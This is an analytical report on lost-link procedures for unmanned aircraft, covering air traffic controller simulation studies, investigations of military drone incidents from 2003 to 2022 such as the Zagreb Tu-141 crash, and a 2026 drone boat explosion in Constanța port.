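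The entry times are the most useful result. Controllers with a printout made their first entry after 43 seconds, compared with 58 for those with the route on screen, but they then spent about another minute correcting it. When the drone turned after only 2 minutes, many controllers hadn't finished entering the route, especially those who had heard it by radio. One controller who was sent the route on screen didn't notice the small "T" that marked it as new, and never entered it.

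We can learn much less about safety from the experiment, because only three losses of separation occurred, too few to analyse. All three happened with on-screen delivery, the method the controllers liked best, but none involved the lost-link drone. Differences in flight time and distance were too small to matter in practice.

Controllers rated the screen higher on nearly everything, but the pilot stayed in radio contact only in the scenarios where the pilot also read out the route. As a result, controllers gave better ratings when they could not talk to the pilot. Thompson and colleagues attribute this to the time and possible errors involved in dictating a long route, and think radio contact would probably be acceptable if the route came some other way. That seems right, but this design can't separate the effect of radio contact from the effect of dictating the route.

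### The 2-minute and 4-minute advice

Thompson and colleagues suggest that controllers should get the lost-link information within 2 minutes, and that the drone should then not turn for at least 4 minutes, particularly if the controllers have no automated help. The two figures are based on rather different evidence.

The controllers in the experiment waited either 1 or 4 minutes for a route. At the end they rated the impact of the short wait at 8.4 out of 10 and that of the long one at 3.7, though they regarded 4 minutes as tolerable. But when the pilot read out the route, they rated overall safety at 6.9 after the short wait and 8.5 after the long one. Some said that a minute hadn't given them enough time to prepare. Two minutes looks like a sensible compromise, but that is a judgement, because the experiment didn't test a 2-minute wait. The wait had no reliable effect on the keypad ratings,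 so not knowing where the drone would go didn't measurably add to the workload.

The entry times support the 4-minute figure more firmly than the ratings do. Controllers who heard the route by radio took 228 seconds on average to finish entering it, which leaves only 12 seconds to spare. The slowest entry took more than 10 minutes, but nearly all were complete within 7, and the researchers thought a delay in that range might work best. The ratings were mixed. Controllers said they wanted more time before the turn, and when they had it, they felt they resolved the lost link slightly more safely (9.0 against 8.7). But they rated the overall safety of the same scenarios slightly lower (8.4 against 8.7). With ten people and dozens of comparisons, some differences of this size are probably due to chance.

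The entry times also affect how to read the George Mason students' results. Their modelled controllers took 57 seconds on average to notice a lost link, well before the drone turned at three minutes. If such a controller then heard the route by radio at once and took the average 228 seconds to enter it, the entry would be finished at 285 seconds, almost two minutes after the drone had turned. The procedure could therefore pass the students' test and still leave the next sector without an automatic warning.

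Following the advice means keeping the drone on its old course for up to 6 minutes after the code appears. The faster of the two simulated drones, a small jet cruising at 330 knots, would cover 33 nautical miles (61 km) in that time. If it had also waited the 240 seconds allowed in the ICAO working paper before declaring a lost link, it would have flown about 100 km since it last heard from its pilot. This works well over Nevada, because the controller already knows the old course and has planned the other traffic around it. But a military drone flying towards a border could enter another country while it waited for the controllers to get ready.

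### Printing the route on published charts

For the second remedy, Thompson and colleagues added lost-link routes as notes to the published departure, arrival and approach charts for Oakland and Hayward airports in California. For example, a drone that lost its link soon after leaving Oakland would continue to a point called ALTAM, fly directly to a point on the arrival side and land by a specified approach. If it lost its link after passing ALTAM, it would continue with its flight plan. A controller who knew the chart and saw where the drone was when the code appeared could work out the route it would follow.

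Ten controllers took part in five pairs, with one person handling arrivals and the other departures. They came from nine facilities and had a median of 10 years' experience, but none had worked with drones. Each pair ran three scenarios with no lost links and 12 with one or two, using a jet or a turboprop. The measures were much the same as in the en route experiment, except that the number of departures replaced flight times. At the end, the controllers ranked the procedures by difficulty.

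| Lost-link procedure | Measured: losses of separation involving any drone | Ranked: average difficulty (higher is harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving drone continues as planned | 2 | 2.8 |
| Departing drone returns at once | 3 | 3.5 |
| Departing drone circles once, then returns | 1 | 3.9 |
| Cruising drone diverts to Hayward | 1 | 5.2 |
| Two drones lose their links | 5 | 5.4 |
| Arriving drone lands against the traffic | 2 | 6.2 |

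There were 14 losses of separation in roughly 60 runs with a lost link and four in roughly 15 runs without one, a rate of about one in four either way. The researchers did no statistical tests on these numbers, which are too small to show that lost links were harmless. They also don't show that lost links made collisions more likely.

The clearest measured effect came from the drone that landed against the traffic. Controllers held back departures to make room for it, and about 20 aircraft took off per run, compared with nearly 27 when the drone landed with the traffic. The drone flew the published route exactly as programmed, but its operator had filed an arrival to suit the forecast wind, and the wind changed after the link failed. Here the controllers' opinions matched the measurements, since they ranked this procedure hardest and gave it the lowest safety rating.

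The controllers' judgments of difficulty didn't always match measured performance. They ranked the diversion to Hayward as fairly difficult, but it had little effect on performance. They also found a departing drone slightly harder to handle if it circled once before returning, though the circle was meant to give them time. Counting all aircraft, there were five losses of separation with the circling procedure and eight with the immediate return, and those with the circle were typically shorter. None of the differences between these two procedures was statistically significant.

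All ten controllers said that published charts were a viable way to tell them about lost-link procedures, and Thompson and colleagues concluded the same. But the controllers rarely opened the charts during the experiment, because they could ask the pilot by radio. Thompson and colleagues recommended further research on what happens when the pilot can't be reached. In effect, the experiment tested whether controllers could manage drones that flew standard routes. It didn't show whether the charts could replace a pilot's explanation, as they would have to in a serious failure.

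The other main recommendation, that each airport should use the same lost-link procedure for every operator, doesn't depend on the charts. Controllers wouldn't have to work out which company's rules apply. The U.S. Air Force would find it hard to comply with a standard procedure on long missions, because its MQ-9 crews change the stored route during the flight.

### NASA's experiment with retired controllers

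Fern, Rorie and Shively, in *UAS Contingency Management*, tested whether the lost-link procedures already in use disrupt traffic. They expected sudden or large manoeuvres to be the most disruptive. Twelve retired controllers, with an average of 25 years in radar approach control, handled a simulated sector feeding Los Angeles International Airport. All had worked at the facility that controls the real airspace.

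Each controller completed ten runs of 17 minutes, with one Predator-like drone among the airliners. In two runs nothing went wrong. The other eight covered four events, twice each: the drone lost its link and turned back after one minute, lost its link and turned back after eight minutes, lost its link but kept to its planned course with a small change of height, or had an oil-pressure failure and headed straight for a nearby air base. The researchers had described lost-link procedures in general terms during training, but hadn't warned the controllers that anything would fail.

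None of the measurements differed significantly between the five conditions. Losses of separation averaged 0.6 per run, ranging from 0.46 with the emergency landing to 0.83 with the one-minute return. Aircraft crossed the sector in almost the same time and distance whatever the drone did, and controllers accepted incoming aircraft from their neighbours about as quickly in every condition. Controllers rated their workload highest in the runs where nothing failed, though not significantly so.

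The controllers nevertheless had clear preferences. For safety, efficiency and workload, they ranked the drone that kept to its course as best, followed by the eight-minute return, the one-minute return and the emergency landing. Yet the emergency landing had the fewest losses of separation. The controllers' judgement could still be right, because experienced people can keep aircraft apart by working harder or drawing on reserves that the measurements don't capture, and they may not have those reserves on a worse day.

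Fern and colleagues urge caution about their result. The controllers were unusually skilled and accustomed to slow police aircraft crossing the sector. Every run included a drone, so its presence alone might have raised the workload as far as it would go. The team also tested no deliberately disruptive procedure, such as circling on the spot as soon as the link failed, so they couldn't tell whether their measurements would have detected a real problem. The experiment shows that very good controllers coped with one drone following a reasonable procedure, but it is weak evidence that the choice of procedure doesn't matter.

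It also doesn't contradict the 4-minute advice. Fern and colleagues measured the flow of traffic through one sector, while the FAA team also timed the typing that alerts the next sector. A controller could keep traffic flowing well but do badly on the typing.

### Rule changes in 2026

The FAA's advice on timing has not become a rule. The current lost-link paragraph sets no deadline for giving the controller the route and no minimum delay before the drone turns. Neither the January changes to the order listed in the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026) nor the latest list in the FAA's *Explanation of Changes* includes that paragraph. The order's next full edition is due on 24 December 2026.

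The main change in 2026 came from Britain, where *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026), by the aviation regulator, the CAA, made 7400 an emergency code for controllers from 7 May. Before flying a drone beyond the pilot's sight in controlled airspace, an operator must tell the affected control units what the drone will do if its link fails. If the link does fail, the pilot contacts them. Controllers therefore don't have to search an American-style authorisation during an incident, but the CAA acknowledges that each drone's path will be unique and may be complex.

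British controllers must treat a drone sending 7400 as an unknown aircraft if it leaves the briefed path or if they have no details of its operation. This rule is useful because controllers know when to stop trusting the plan. The UK CAA also says that ICAO is developing a common lost-link procedure. For now, even the 7400 signal is not used worldwide, according to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400 the UK introduces a new code for UAS*.

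Neither rule change is a new test of the timings, and neither is NASA's simulation of drone flights into Fort Worth, because no controller was directing the traffic. Repeating the en route scenarios with a 2-minute wait, heavier traffic and several lost links at once would be far more informative than another round of questionnaires.

### What the simulations take for granted

In all three experiments, the researchers scripted the drone's path to follow its procedure, so the controllers never had to decide whether to believe the plan they had received. Real drones are less reliable. Fern and colleagues cite incident reports of drones that left their assigned altitude or turned unexpectedly after losing their links in civil airspace. None of the experiments measured what happens when a controller clears the wrong route because the plan was mistaken.

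None of the experiments involved jamming. The drones' navigation kept working, and in the FAA's simulations their transponders also reported the lost link as intended. Jamming could affect every drone in the area, but the en route experiment never had more than one lost link at a time, and the terminal experiment never had more than two. The controllers ranked two simultaneous lost links as the second-hardest case, even though both drones followed published routes and both pilots could still talk to controllers.

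The experiments also assume that the drone belongs to someone who will help. In NASA's simulation and the terminal one, the pilot was always on the radio. In the en route simulation, the supervisor's printout represented information that the pilot might have phoned in, and the researchers decided when it arrived. They didn't test how long a real crew would need to find the current route and get it to the right controller, but they recommended studying it. If that takes 10 minutes, a well-designed screen for the controller won't make up for the delay.

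With a foreign military drone, the controller may have no authorisation to look up, no pilot to call and no transponder signal at all.

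## Official investigations of military failures from 2003 to 2022

Every drone in the simulations flew the procedure that the researchers had written for it, but military investigators mostly deal with machines that did something else. Six cases between 2003 and 2022 show roughly how much investigators can reconstruct. A British board of inquiry examined the Patriot shootdown of 2003, and a Croatian commission examined the Zagreb crash of 2022. The accounts of four American drones lost or led astray in between come from official statements and the press, and contain much less about causes.

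### A British jet classified as a missile, 2003

The Patriot is an American missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object on radar by how it flies and by other signs, such as whether it answers an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. One class is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and could destroy the Patriot battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's finding that the criteria for this class were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The rules of engagement allowed a crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence.

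At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. (It was still 22 March in GMT, and accounts give both dates.) As the jet began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, its flight path met the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen showed one coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no answer and fired, killing the pilot and the navigator.

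The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but it hadn't focused on spotting false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed. The crew read the screen correctly and followed their rules but still misidentified the jet, because the criteria for the symbol were much looser than its name suggested. Operators need to know how easily a symbol can appear by mistake, as well as what it means.

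The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't show. Ground crew had checked the set before engine start, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The Tornado's crew thought it was working, so they had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed.

Others in the coalition had information that might have prevented the shot. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without that wider information, but a person still decided to fire. Nobody had loaded the unencrypted IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used, and the planners of the return routes hadn't allowed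 for the Patriots' positions. The battery's missile worked as designed, so the payload played no part in the confusion.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a separate investigation by US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing rules without negligence. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. These findings are compatible, because a crew can follow bad rules. But the British findings are more useful for preventing another accident, since other friendly aircraft with failed transponders could have met the same criteria.

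The board made 12 recommendations. The five in the published summary include research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination between airspace planners and users. The commander who reviewed the findings added that every aircraft should have its IFF checked after take-off and that the cockpit should warn of every kind of IFF failure. The board thought the existing classification criteria were far too loose for the known threat from Iraq, but none of the published recommendations is to tighten them. The criteria were American, and according to the summary, British liaison officers were to follow up on what the US did after its own inquiry.

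### A Reaper shot down by its own side, 2009

A Reaper that loses its uplink should fly the emergency mission its crew has loaded. On 13 September 2009, a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan stopped responding and stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. The crew had lost "positive control", which Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* defines as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it commands. According to U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), a manned aircraft brought the drone down in remote northern Afghanistan, where it hit a mountainside at about 5:30 a.m. There were no reports of civilian injuries or damage.

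The crew knew they had lost control and seem to have had time to try other remedies. An Air Force spokesman said the order to fire came only after they had exhausted every option for regaining control, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*. The pilot of an F-15E then fired a Sidewinder missile at the aircraft.

More details emerged the following year in leaked military documents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, drawing on a New York Times report about the documents, says that the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan. After the missile hit its engine, the ground crew regained the link at the last minute and steered the aircraft into the mountain. If that is right, the crew chose where an armed aircraft would crash and had much more control than the official statement suggests.

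The statement describes the Reaper's general purpose as a "hunter-killer" but doesn't say what this one carried or mention any warning to Tajikistan. That mattered little, but if the shot had missed, Tajik air defences would have needed to know the drone's course and weapons within minutes.

It is less clear why the emergency mission didn't turn the aircraft round. The mission may never have started, or it may have started with the wrong route, as happened to another Reaper in 2017. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* announced that a board would investigate, but gave no cause and so no recommendations. The case is good evidence that an air force can contain a flyaway when it controls the airspace and the ground below is empty, but it provides little evidence about what went wrong inside the drone.

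### A helicopter that flew towards Washington, 2010

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an unmanned helicopter weighing about 1.4 tonnes. A Navy commander quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said that when it loses its link, a program should immediately return it to its airfield to land. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) reported instead that it was supposed to circle, and Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reported that it was supposed to land. The Navy's version is the one to trust, but a controller would have cleared different airspace under each of the three.

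On 2 August 2010, operators lost the link to a Fire Scout about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland, and it veered away from the base, FlightGlobal reports. It flew about 23 miles (37 km) at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of the restricted airspace around the capital. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said the aircraft was about 40 miles from the city, though some headlines put it above Washington.

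The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. That took about half an hour, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters Nearly Sent to Intercept Runaway Drone That Veered Off Course*, and the helicopter then landed safely at Webster Field, part of the same naval base. No conflicts with other aircraft were reported.

The Navy says the FAA was told that the intruder was a Navy aircraft. That information was useful even without a prediction of its route, because an unidentified aircraft heading for the capital looks like an attack, and fighters had nearly set off to intercept it. The public learned of the incident on 25 August, more than three weeks later. The Navy was testing this type of aircraft for surveillance, and Engadget's remark that rockets or missiles could have made the incident serious implies that it carried none. This is weak evidence that the aircraft was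 unarmed, which could matter in deciding whether to shoot it down.

The Navy blamed a software anomaly, but one of its captains, Tim Dunigan, gave Aviation Week a fuller account, which The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) summarises as a software error combined with a user action. FlightGlobal reported that the Navy changed both the software and the operating procedures before the Fire Scout flew again on 10 October. The change in procedures fits Dunigan's account better, because a software fix alone would not have stopped operators from repeating the action.

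### A lost drone found 625 miles away, 2017

The RQ-7 Shadow is a small US Army surveillance drone that soldiers control by direct radio link rather than by satellite. According to SOFREP, the link reaches up to about 80 miles and the drones usually fly on a preset bearing. Air safety investigator Thomas Farrier writes in *Unmanned Aircraft System Accidents* that the Shadow has two control links and appears to have fewer accidents from link failure as a result, though such failures still happen.

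The Army lost a drone at 5:16 p.m. on 31 January 2017, during a training flight from Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona. It searched widely in Arizona, found nothing, and concluded that the drone had probably crashed and disintegrated in the area, according to Army Times' *Army drone that vanished on Arizona flight found in Colorado*. On 9 February a hiker found the drone in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado, with one wing missing. It had travelled about 625 miles in a straight line and must have climbed above 12,000 feet to clear the mountains.

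The Shadow's normal range of 77 miles, which Fortune (2017) contrasts with the flight, is how far away the crew can control the drone. How far it can fly without them depends on fuel and wind. A circle with a radius of 625 miles covers about 66 times the area of one with a radius of 77 miles, so searchers who use the control range can easily miss the aircraft.

Because the Army mistakenly believed the drone had broken up near its base, it had no reason to warn controllers or police two states away. Local police and soldiers from Fort Carson in Colorado went to the site only after the hiker found the drone, UAS Vision reports. The Army's announcement, as reported in KGUN 9's *Fort Huachuca finds missing drone in Colorado*, gives the drone's model, unit and value of $1.5 million, but not what was on board.

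After the discovery, a Fort Huachuca spokeswoman said that an investigation was the next step. Weather data showed strong winds blowing into Colorado that day, which suggested that the jet stream had carried the drone north. Wind could explain much of the distance, but not why the drone kept flying after it lost contact with its crew, which is what a controller would most want to know if it happened again.

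### A disputed bomb in Zagreb, 2022

The Tu-141 is a Soviet reconnaissance drone, 14 metres long and weighing more than six tonnes, that lands itself by parachute. Croatia's chief air force investigator, Mario Pocinok, explained in N1's *Prosecutor's office* (2022) that the landing sequence starts according to the fuel left, the distance flown and other preset values. On 10 March 2022, one flew from Ukraine over Romania and Hungary into Croatia. The Croatian Ministry of Defence's *Minister Banožić and Admiral Hranj on the crash* (2022) says that it crossed the border at 22:57, flying at 700 km/h and a height of 1,300 metres, and crashed in the Jarun district of Zagreb at 23:04.

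The commission found that the main parachute hadn't been fully attached, so the drone released it and, with its engine no longer running, went into free fall. Early reports that the drone had run out of fuel are compatible with this finding, because the fuel level helps determine when the landing sequence begins. The black box might have settled the matter, but it was too badly damaged to read. The drone fell beside student residences housing 4,500 people and injured nobody. It damaged nearly 100 parked vehicles according to The Journal (2022), though N1 had earlier counted about 40.

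No government admitted to operating the drone, so what its operators believed is unknown. RFE/RL's *Drone That Crashed Last Month In Zagreb Was Carrying Explosives, Investigators Say* records that Ukraine and Russia each denied launching the drone from territory they controlled and blamed the other. Someone had painted over a red star on its wing in blue and yellow, the colours of Ukraine's flag. Ukraine's defence minister said his country certainly hadn't launched it towards Croatia, according to the Croatian news agency Hina. That wording doesn't rule out a Ukrainian drone that went astray.

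#### Forty minutes without a warning

Croatia had only seven minutes to react between the drone crossing its border and crashing, though its allies had detected it earlier. N1's *Romanian defence ministry issues press release regarding drone crash in Zagreb* (2022) reports that Romanian radar picked it up for under three minutes, from about 22:23 Zagreb time. The Budapest Times' *Hungary air defence detected, tracked drone that crashed in Zagreb* (2022) reports that Hungary's air defence tracked it until it left Hungarian airspace. The Hungarian ministry added that it was wary of provocations and preferred to inspect an aircraft before acting. This was a reasonable argument against shooting the drone down, but it gave Hungary no reason to avoid warning Croatia.

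Official accounts differ on how long the drone flew over Hungary. Romania's exit time and Croatia's entry time are 31 minutes apart, but Croatia's president said the flight over Hungary took more than 40 minutes, in a statement quoted in The War Zone's *Tu-141 “Strizh” Missile-Like Drone From The War In Ukraine*. TimesLIVE's *Stray Soviet-era drone from Ukraine raises Nato defence concerns* (2022) describes how the three countries' air defences couldn't combine intermittent radar blips into a single flight path, which may partly explain the difference. NATO's secretary general said the alliance had tracked the drone, but Croatia's prime minister, Andrej Plenković, said his country received no notice before it arrived.

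#### Five weeks to establish the payload

On the morning after the Zagreb crash, Croatia's defence minister said there was no room for fear. Two days later he announced that some fragments contained traces of explosive and parts of an aerial bomb, and that workers had therefore removed the wreck more carefully (Croatian Ministry of Defence, *Defence Minister about the aircraft crash in Zagreb*, 2022). Anyone who approached the crater on the first night did so without this information.

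Several military analysts disagreed with the minister and thought the fragments came from a system for destroying the drone and its data, according to N1's *Military experts disagree with claims that drone carried a 120 kg bomb*. A retired air force pilot argued that a bomb would have blown away half the nearby dormitory. His argument assumed a blast in the open, but Croatian television reported that the drone had exploded underground after burying itself in soft earth.

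On 15 March, NATO's Stoltenberg (2022) said in *Press conference* that preliminary information pointed to an unarmed drone that had gone off course and run out of fuel. Plenković contradicted him the same day in the Croatian government's *Investigation should establish all the circumstances, we continue cooperation with our partners*, saying that the drone was armed, that nobody had known this on the first night, and that Stoltenberg's information was perhaps a few days old. Both men were probably reporting in good faith what they had last heard.

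On 23 March prosecutors said that an examination of the metal fragments had identified an aerial bomb with a fuse, but that tests for explosive were inconclusive, according to N1's *Ballistic report* (2022). The commission's full findings followed on 13 April and drew on 47 bomb fragments, a fuse with Cyrillic markings and a crater 5.5 metres wide. The bomb would normally hold 40 to 46 kg of TNT, but the chemists found no military or commercial explosive. They concluded that someone had filled it with an unconventional substance that decomposed completely when the bomb exploded.

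The fragments and fuse are strong evidence of a bomb, and they show why a negative test for explosives doesn't prove that a drone was unarmed. They don't show who fitted the bomb or where it was supposed to go, and the investigators declined to guess. When the findings were announced, Croatia had not yet sent them to NATO.

Governments had to decide whether this might have been an attack, so they cared a great deal whether the explosive was a bomb or a self-destruct charge. That distinction was much less important to people near the wreck, who, as with the decoy at Osiny, needed to know whether any live explosive remained.

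The findings covered only the cause of the crash and the physical evidence. Proposals for change came from politicians. Plenković promised more money for the armed forces and air defence, and Stoltenberg called for better radars and more information sharing among allies.

### An unarmed drone in Arkansas, 2020

Police in Lavaca, Arkansas, had an easier job when a 460-pound (209 kg) Shadow drone crashed in the town. DroneXL's *460-pound drone flown by Arkansas Army National Guard crashed in Lavaca* reports that soldiers lost the connection while flying it over neighbouring Fort Chaffee. The drone left the base and came down near a centre for elderly people. A captain in the county sheriff's office could tell reporters that it was unarmed and used only for observation. The National Guard confirmed it owned the drone and sent a team to secure the site.

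Nobody needed a laboratory because the owner was nearby and willing to talk. The captain presumably relied on what the Guard had told him, so his assurance depended on the accuracy of the Guard's records. But it was available when people were deciding whether to go near the wreck. In Zagreb, the equivalent information took almost five weeks to assemble, and it would have been far more useful on the first night.

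### Which failures get investigated

Investigators can explain a failure best when they have physical evidence and cooperative witnesses. The Tornado board had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American personnel, so it could trace the accident from a power failure in the jet to a missing set of codes in the battery. With less evidence, a formal inquiry may only restate the problem. After a Predator disappeared in September 2017, a U.S. Air Force board concluded that the link had failed and the crew couldn't restore it, for unknown reasons. Another Predator vanished in May 2009 after losing its return link, and Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) says that no one had located a crash site.

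We can't tell from a collection of such reports how common these failures are. Farrier recommends giving the lowest priority to malfunctions that don't affect manned aircraft and offer no lessons beyond the drone involved. Otherwise, he argues, investigators would have more data than they could handle. He also thinks they must consider whether anyone is likely to act on their recommendations, and he warns that an inquiry may not seem worth the cost unless somebody has been hurt. He was writing mainly about civil aviation, but military investigators have limited time too. Choosing cases this way is a sensible use of that time, but the resulting reports aren't a representative sample of failures.

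Outside counts have a different gap because they include only crashes. Daily Herald's *War zones* reports that the Washington Post gathered more than 50,000 pages of records and counted over 400 large US military drones that had crashed in major accidents since 2001. Drone Wars UK's *Drone crash database* combines official reports, leaked files and press coverage, and the organisation says it is almost certainly incomplete. The Fire Scout flew half an hour in the wrong direction and landed undamaged, so neither total would include it, even though its failure behaviour plainly did not work. Crash counts also can't give a rate without the number of flights or hours flown.

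Crash totals can also mislead about causes. White (2026) cites a database showing roughly 40 Reapers lost since the United States stepped up hostilities with Iran in 2025, but most of them were shot down. Using that total to measure faulty software would badly overestimate the problem.

Secrecy keeps some failures out of the public record and limits what is known about others. Britain lost a Reaper in December 2021 at an undisclosed location. Eighteen months later the defence ministry described the aircraft as awaiting repair, and it admitted the loss only after campaigners appealed against its refusal to give an update, according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD admits British Reaper drone written off after 2021 crash* (2024). In the United States, Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026) announced the findings on a Reaper crash almost a year after it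 happened. The Air Force disclosed how often the crew had flown in the previous month, but not the country where the aircraft crashed.

These reports do sometimes mention the payload, but too late to help anyone at the scene. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009) states that a Predator that lost contact and crashed on 20 April 2009 was carrying one Hellfire missile, but the report came out on 24 November, seven months later.

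## Case reports of armed drones that strayed abroad in 2026

Croatia had nobody to ask about the drone that crashed in Zagreb, because no government admitted to operating it. European countries that dealt with stray armed drones in 2026 often did have someone to ask. Many of the drones were Ukrainian, the countries supported Ukraine, and Ukraine did not want to harm their people. Kyiv could have called to tell them where a drone was heading and what it carried. Ministry statements and press reports on five cases give a rough idea of when such calls came and how people managed without them.

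### The drone boat at Berth 78

Constanța is Romania's largest port, and Ukraine exports grain through it. On the morning of 5 June, a Ukrainian drone boat blew up there, about 500 metres from an oil terminal, according to MarineLink's *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port* (2026). The explosion injured nobody. Romania's defence ministry asked Ukraine 14 questions, and four weeks after the explosion it published a summary of the answers and its own timeline, both of which appear in Observator News' *Explicaţia Ucrainei la o lună de la drona explodată la Constanța* (2026).

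| Time | Event | What it let Romanian responders do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June, afternoon | Ukraine loses contact with four Sargan-3000 drone boats about 250 km from the Romanian coast | Nothing, because Romania didn't know |
| 5 June, 06:20 | Naval command hears of a floating object near Berth 78 | Inform the coast guard and the intelligence service, and get bomb disposal divers ready |
| 09:54 | Ukraine reports the loss of the four boats and the period in which they will self-destruct | Clear the berth |
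| 10:27 | The boat at Berth 78 explodes | Search the sea by helicopter and warn shipping about the others |
| About 11:00 | A coast guard ship sees a second explosion, outside the port | Account for two boats |
| About 13:00 | The coast guard hears from merchant ships about two more explosions | Account for all four |
| 14:35 | The authorities end the response | Lift the restrictions |

The boats were bound for the eastern Black Sea, away from Romania, when Ukraine lost contact with them near Sevastopol. Ukraine thinks Russian electronic warfare was the most likely cause. Without a link, it could no longer see or steer the boats, or cancel their self-destruction.

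Ukraine warned Romania 33 minutes before the explosion, more than three and a half hours after the first report from Berth 78. If "afternoon" means noon to 6 p.m., Ukraine had by then known for 16 to 22 hours that the boats were missing.

Those 33 minutes were enough to get everyone out. Radu Miruță, Romania's interim defence minister, said the warning let responders do it in 10 to 15 minutes, according to Libertatea's *Ucraina a răspuns la întrebările României despre explozia dronei la Constanța* (2026). On the evening of the explosion, however, the Romanian government attributed the evacuation to the boat's self-destruct signal, which it said responders had detected at about 10:25, three minutes before the blast. Three minutes is too short for an evacuation that took at least 10, so it probably began earlier, as Miruță and the ministry's timeline both have it.

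Ukraine's message also changed the job of the bomb disposal divers, who had been preparing since 06:20 to deal with an unidentified object. Once they knew it would explode that morning, the sensible course was to stay away. Without the times, they would have faced a timer of unknown length near an oil terminal.

The number of boats was nearly as useful as the times, because Romania knew from it that three more were somewhere at sea and when to stop looking. The ministry ended the response after matching the explosions seen from ships with Ukraine's information about the four boats. If Ukraine had mentioned only "several" boats, nobody could have been sure that the last one had gone.

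Romania knew less about the payload. Miruță said that a boat of this type can carry up to 300 kg of explosive, but this one may have carried much less. It is hard to infer the payload from the model name. Adevărul's *Dronele navale ale Ucrainei au ajuns să se confrunte direct* describes Sargan-3000s that carry a remotely controlled gun turret, and notes that Ukraine has given few details about the boat. Romania had also found and dealt with four other sea drones before the explosion in the port, and it found another afterwards. Only some of these five carried explosives, according to BlackSeaNews' *Румунія заявила про знищення морських дронів у Чорному морі*.

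Nobody has properly explained how the boat got into the port. Its engine was probably running for much of the way, because to reach the berth by 06:20 it must have covered the 250 km at an average of roughly 14 to 20 km/h, much faster than a current would carry it. Several accounts nevertheless say that it drifted. Інше ТВ's *У Румунії після детонації українського морського дрона задумались, а чи готова Констанца* (2026) reports that it then travelled more than 6.5 km through the port and turned several times without being detected. The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026) adds that it passed through a gap only 60 feet (18 metres) wide behind a pier and became tangled in a floating pollution barrier.

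Russian jamming may have affected the boat's navigation, or the boat may have been following a stored route from a wrong position estimate. The published answers don't cover what a Sargan-3000 is designed to do when its link fails. Ukraine couldn't have told Romania where the boats were, but it presumably knew what instructions they carried. Even a rough description, such as whether the boats stop, circle or keep going, would have let the Romanian navy work out whether its coast was within reach.

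### Ukraine's warning and Romania's complaint

On the day of the explosion, Ukraine's foreign ministry spokesperson, Heorhii Tykhyi, said the navy had informed Romania "in a timely manner". Marica's *Constanța Port drone explosion* reports that the navy said it had passed on the information needed to prevent civilian casualties. Miruță complained the same day that the boat had been visible since about 6 a.m. but Ukraine had called only at about 10, according to European Pravda's *Міноборони Румунії* (2026). He had telephoned the Ukrainian defence minister to say that Romania expected to hear when Ukraine lost control of a boat, not hours later.

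Ukraine and Romania judged the timing of the warning against different moments. Ukraine's warning came early enough for everyone to get out before the explosion. Romania measured the delay from when a warning would first have been useful, which Miruță then put at 6 a.m. According to an early press account, repeated by Інше ТВ, Ukraine lost control at about that hour. In later answers, Ukraine said it had lost control the previous afternoon, which made the delay at least four times as long as the one Miruță had complained about.

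In Ukraine's defence, the boats were heading the other way when it lost sight of them, and it had no particular reason to think of Constanța. It told Romania that it had given the warning as soon as it identified the risk. But Ukraine knew that four armed boats were loose in an enclosed sea, and presumably knew when they would explode. A message with those two facts would have been worth sending on the evening of 4 June, even without the boats' position. The port could have watched its entrance overnight, and anyone who saw a strange object at dawn would have known what it might be. An open notice to shipping would also have informed Russia, which is part of a wider dispute about secrecy, but a call to a friendly navy need not have.

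Romania has the better of this argument, I would say, if one were judging only the timing.

Luck also contributed to the outcome. The boat came to rest beside a pier where Romania's sea rescue agency has its offices, and the agency's staff reported it. Інше ТВ points out that the boat could have reached the oil terminal or a store of nitrogen fertiliser. If nobody had noticed it where it stopped, responders would have had to spend part of their 33 minutes searching.

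It is also unclear which country contacted the other. The Romanian government said on 5 June that its authorities contacted Ukraine after identifying the boat, and that Ukraine then confirmed the loss of four. In the defence ministry's timeline, Ukraine contacted Romania. President Nicușor Dan said that Ukraine had notified Romania in advance and that every agency had followed its procedures. If the 5 June statement is right, the warning depended on somebody in Constanța spotting the boat, and Ukraine deserves less credit for it.

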